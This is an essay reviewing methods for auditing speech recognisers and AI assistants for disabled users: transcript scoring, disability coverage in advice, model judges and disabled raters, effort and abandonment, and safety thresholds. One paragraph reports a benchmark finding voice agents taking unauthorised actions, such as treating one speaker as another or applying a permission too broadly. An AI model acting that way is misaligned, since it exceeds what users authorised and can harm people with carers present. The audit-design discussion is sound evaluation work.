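Testing more groups makes auditors more likely to find a gap that isn't real. If they test eight groups and none has a real gap, there is about a 34% chance that at least one will appear to have one. *evalci* (2026) describes standalone software that corrects for every comparison made, not just those someone chooses to report.

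### What counts as an error

Auditors of a speech recogniser first have to decide what the right transcript is. *What Counts as an Error?* tested 11 recognisers on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter. The researchers scored each transcript against the words the person intended and against everything the person uttered, including repetitions. The ranking depended on the choice:

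| Recogniser | WER, words intended | WER, words uttered |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% (1st) | 22.0% (2nd) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% (2nd) | 25.0% (3rd) |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% (5th) | 17.2% (1st) |

The likely reason is that Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already written, so they tend to leave out repetitions. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it keeps them. Keeping repetitions suits speech therapists, but an assistant that used the CTC model would make about twice as many errors about what people meant as one that used Canary.

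Even with the right reference transcript, a score can misjudge how much an error matters. One recogniser wrote "20 percent environmental" for "twenty percent environmental", which means the same thing but gives a word error rate of 33%. Measures that compare meanings can also mislead. BERTScore, a popular one on which a perfect match scores 1, gave 0.84 to "your your bullet" as a transcript of "you're a bully". It also gave 0.86 to both "to calgary center" and "to cali or centers" when the speaker had said "to callier center".

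An audit can avoid some of this by scoring what the assistant does with the transcript. "20 percent" would then carry no penalty, and giving directions to Calgary would count as a failure.

### Whether answers consider disabled people at all

An assistant could adapt well to disabled users and still leave disabled people out of its advice to others, such as a manager planning an office. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 questions, including how workplaces can become more accessible, and counted how many of nine kinds of disability each answer addressed. The models' averages ranged from about four of the nine to about six (proportions of 0.435 to 0.638).

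GPT-4.1 had the highest average. It addressed vision impairments in 32 of its 35 answers but speech impairments in only 9, and it discussed speech in detail only once. No model addressed speech impairments in more than 12 answers.

All 35 questions were about accessibility or inclusion, so the study does not show how models answer questions that mention neither. They probably leave out even more in those answers. The score is also a rough guide to the quality of advice. Dash and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, which leaves little room to cover nine kinds of disability. A Llama model with one billion parameters scored higher than a Qwen model with 72 billion (0.581 against 0.533), which suggests that the score partly rewards listing categories. A prompt that named all nine kinds and asked for advice on each raised four models' scores by only 0.03 to 0.05.

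A more useful test would start with ordinary questions and ask disabled people which barrier matters most in each. If a restaurant owner asks how to set up an automated booking line, a good answer would mention a way to book without speaking, but would not need a paragraph on each of the other eight categories.

### Who should judge the answers

Using a language model as a judge is cheap, and it works best when the task is to find something in a text. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two model judges agreed closely with human annotators when the task was to extract and verify details. Dash and colleagues made their judges quote the relevant passage before scoring it. The two judges' agreement (kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.71 on whether an answer addressed a disability and 0.63 on how detailed it was. But two models can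 make the same mistake, and the study had no disabled raters to catch it.

Models are less dependable judges of respect. NDBench's two judges, for example, disagreed badly about infantilising language, although AccessEval's judge matched human ratings of general quality well. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, had 175 disabled people in the US and India and eight models rate social media comments for ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people, from 0 to 10. These are the average ratings for the 85 comments that an earlier dataset had classed as ableist:

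| Raters | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Disabled people in the US | 6.5 |
| Disabled people in India | 7.0 |
| Four US models | 7.6 to 9.3 |
| Four Indian models | 4.0 to 7.0 |

Two of the Indian models matched the Indian participants' average rating. One of them, Gajendra, rated harmless comments 3.9, compared with the participants' 2.4, so it was worse at telling the two kinds apart. All eight models were more lenient when the same comments were in Hindi. The two groups of people also rated comments differently, with a correlation of only 0.55, so an audit of a product sold in India needs Indian raters.

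Some evidence supports using models as judges. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked more than 100 disabled people to compare GPT-4o's comments on ableist passages with comments compiled from 110 other disabled people. The participants agreed equally with both but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and easier to read. They valued the human comments for their emotional depth and cultural grounding.

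The comparison's design favoured the model, though. The human annotators had to keep each explanation under 300 characters and leave out personal examples. The researchers then merged the annotators' work, so the model, as a single author, was bound to sound more consistent. GPT-4o had also written the stories. The result suggests that a model can explain ableism acceptably, but not that it can tell whether an answer would feel condescending to the person who asked.

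A judge with a slight preference for elaborate prose could even create a false gap. Suppose 10% of answers to both groups are bad and the judge catches all of them, but it also wrongly fails 5% of the good elaborate answers that typical users get and 10% of the good plain answers that atypical users get. The audit would show failure rates of 14.5% and 19%, a gap almost as large as the one the audit was designed to detect. To correct for this, people should rate a random sample of answers to each of the four messages, so that the auditors can estimate the judge's errors separately for each.

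Disabled people and specialists could divide the judging as they would for training examples, and a model could apply the checklists. Smith and colleagues paid annotators $4.50 for a 15-minute task, plus up to $4 for those who took longer, often because they used assistive technology. Paying for the extra time keeps slower raters in the study. But every annotator had at least a bachelor's degree, which would exclude many of the people plain answers are meant for.

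### Effort, abandonment and wrong actions

Two people may get the same result with very different amounts of work. Suppose a task has five steps, and an assistant misunderstands 5% of one user's messages and 40% of another's. If both users repeat themselves until it understands, the first needs 5.3 messages on average and the second needs 8.3. If they give up after two failures on the same step, the first finishes 99% of the time and the second only 42%. Reporting that the assistant understands 60% of the second user's messages would therefore overstate how often that user finishes the task.

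Auditors should therefore count extra messages, repeats and abandoned tasks, and treat abandoned tasks as failures. Scoring only completed conversations would leave the second user's worst experiences out of the results. Auditors should also record time, because an extra question that takes one person three seconds to answer may take someone typing with their eyes two minutes. Fewer messages are not always better, since asking "Friday the 4th?" may prevent a wrong delivery.

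Recordings cannot measure this effort, because a recorded speaker cannot repeat a request or hang up. Simulated users can do both, but *Voice Agents* (2026) warns that they may revise instructions, withdraw consent or correct an action in unrealistic ways. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, an automated judge agreed strongly with clinicians, but the realism of the simulated users was mixed. Simulations are still useful for finding obvious faults before disabled participants spend their time on the system.

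For an agent, the auditors also need to check what it changed. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) points out that tests of whether an agent chooses the right tool do not verify that the tool completed the task. In the parcel example, the auditors should look up the delivery date in the company's records and check that the agent did not also change the address.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* passes an agent only if it uses exactly the expected tools with every detail correct. When speakers changed their minds mid-sentence, GPT-Realtime passed 59% of the time and a system that combined Whisper with GPT-4o passed 18%. Only 21 scenarios tested this, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

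An agent may also complete the task but do something nobody authorised. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents that serve several people at once, and checks for unauthorised actions even when the task appears to have succeeded. Its case study describes agents that confused one speaker with another or applied a permission too broadly. These errors are a particular risk for people who have a carer or interpreter in the room. An audit should include such conversations and check that the agent does not treat a carer's remark as the user's consent.

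### Failures that a good average cannot offset

Some failures are too serious to average with anything else. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes judging medical voice systems in six areas:

- recognising speech that matters clinically
- preserving what the patient meant
- fitting local clinical practice
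- noticing danger and reaching a human who can help
- giving spoken advice that the patient can understand and act on
- governance

The areas are "non-compensatory", meaning a good result in one cannot make up for a critical failure in another. If a system scored 95 in five areas and 40 in noticing danger, it would fail despite an average of 86. Before testing, the organisation would state what the system is for, and clinicians would judge which failures are critical. In Hussein's hypothetical example, a Somali-language system follows up patients after surgery, and one missed warning sign could stop its release even if its average were good.

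Hussein calls the framework an untested conceptual proposal and sets no universal numerical thresholds. Choosing them will be hard, because showing that a failure is rare takes a lot of testing. If auditors see no critical failures in 300 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 conversations with no critical failures, and more if the same patients took part repeatedly.

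A strict rule could also hurt the people it should protect. A hospital might respond to a failed audit by offering the system only to patients with typical speech and leaving the others in a telephone queue. The audit should therefore test the telephone service too, since staff miss warning signs and callers hang up while they wait.

The same principle would work outside medicine for a short list of failures, such as paying the wrong person or leaving someone with no way to reach a human. Most faults of style do not belong on the list, because companies would have a strong reason to test less if one condescending sentence could block a release.

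### Privacy, and who could run the audit

An audit collects recognisable voices and links them to disabilities, so it should collect as little as possible. The four-part test needs only a message, a confirmed meaning and a stated need. Auditors might also need diagnoses to recruit a balanced group, but they can store those separately. Paid volunteers are a better source than customer logs, because finding disabled people in logs usually means guessing who is disabled.

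Publishing results for very small groups could identify someone, but merging them into a larger group could hide a complete failure. One compromise is to report that, say, 3 of 40 participants could not complete any task, without naming their conditions.

Developers can audit a model before release and fix the problems they find. A bank or delivery company that uses the model has to repeat the test on its own service, because its pause limit and system prompt may undo the developer's work. Both the developer and the company have an interest in good results, so outsiders should test as well. The four-part test requires only ordinary access to a product, so a charity or university could run it without the company's help if the terms of use allow. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the recogniser or the language model was at fault.

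Finding participants, especially people with rare or very severe conditions, would be harder than paying them. If 164 people each had 20 five-minute conversations, the total would be 273 hours, which would cost about £4,100 at £15 an hour. Several charities could share one panel of volunteers and use it to test many products, as long as they did not call on the same people too often.

A published audit should give the date, the version and settings tested, the number of people, and the range of uncertainty around each gap. Auditors should keep some test messages secret so developers cannot train on them, and repeat the audit after major updates. Companies are unlikely to publish poor results voluntarily, but a large customer such as a health service could make publication a condition of buying the system.
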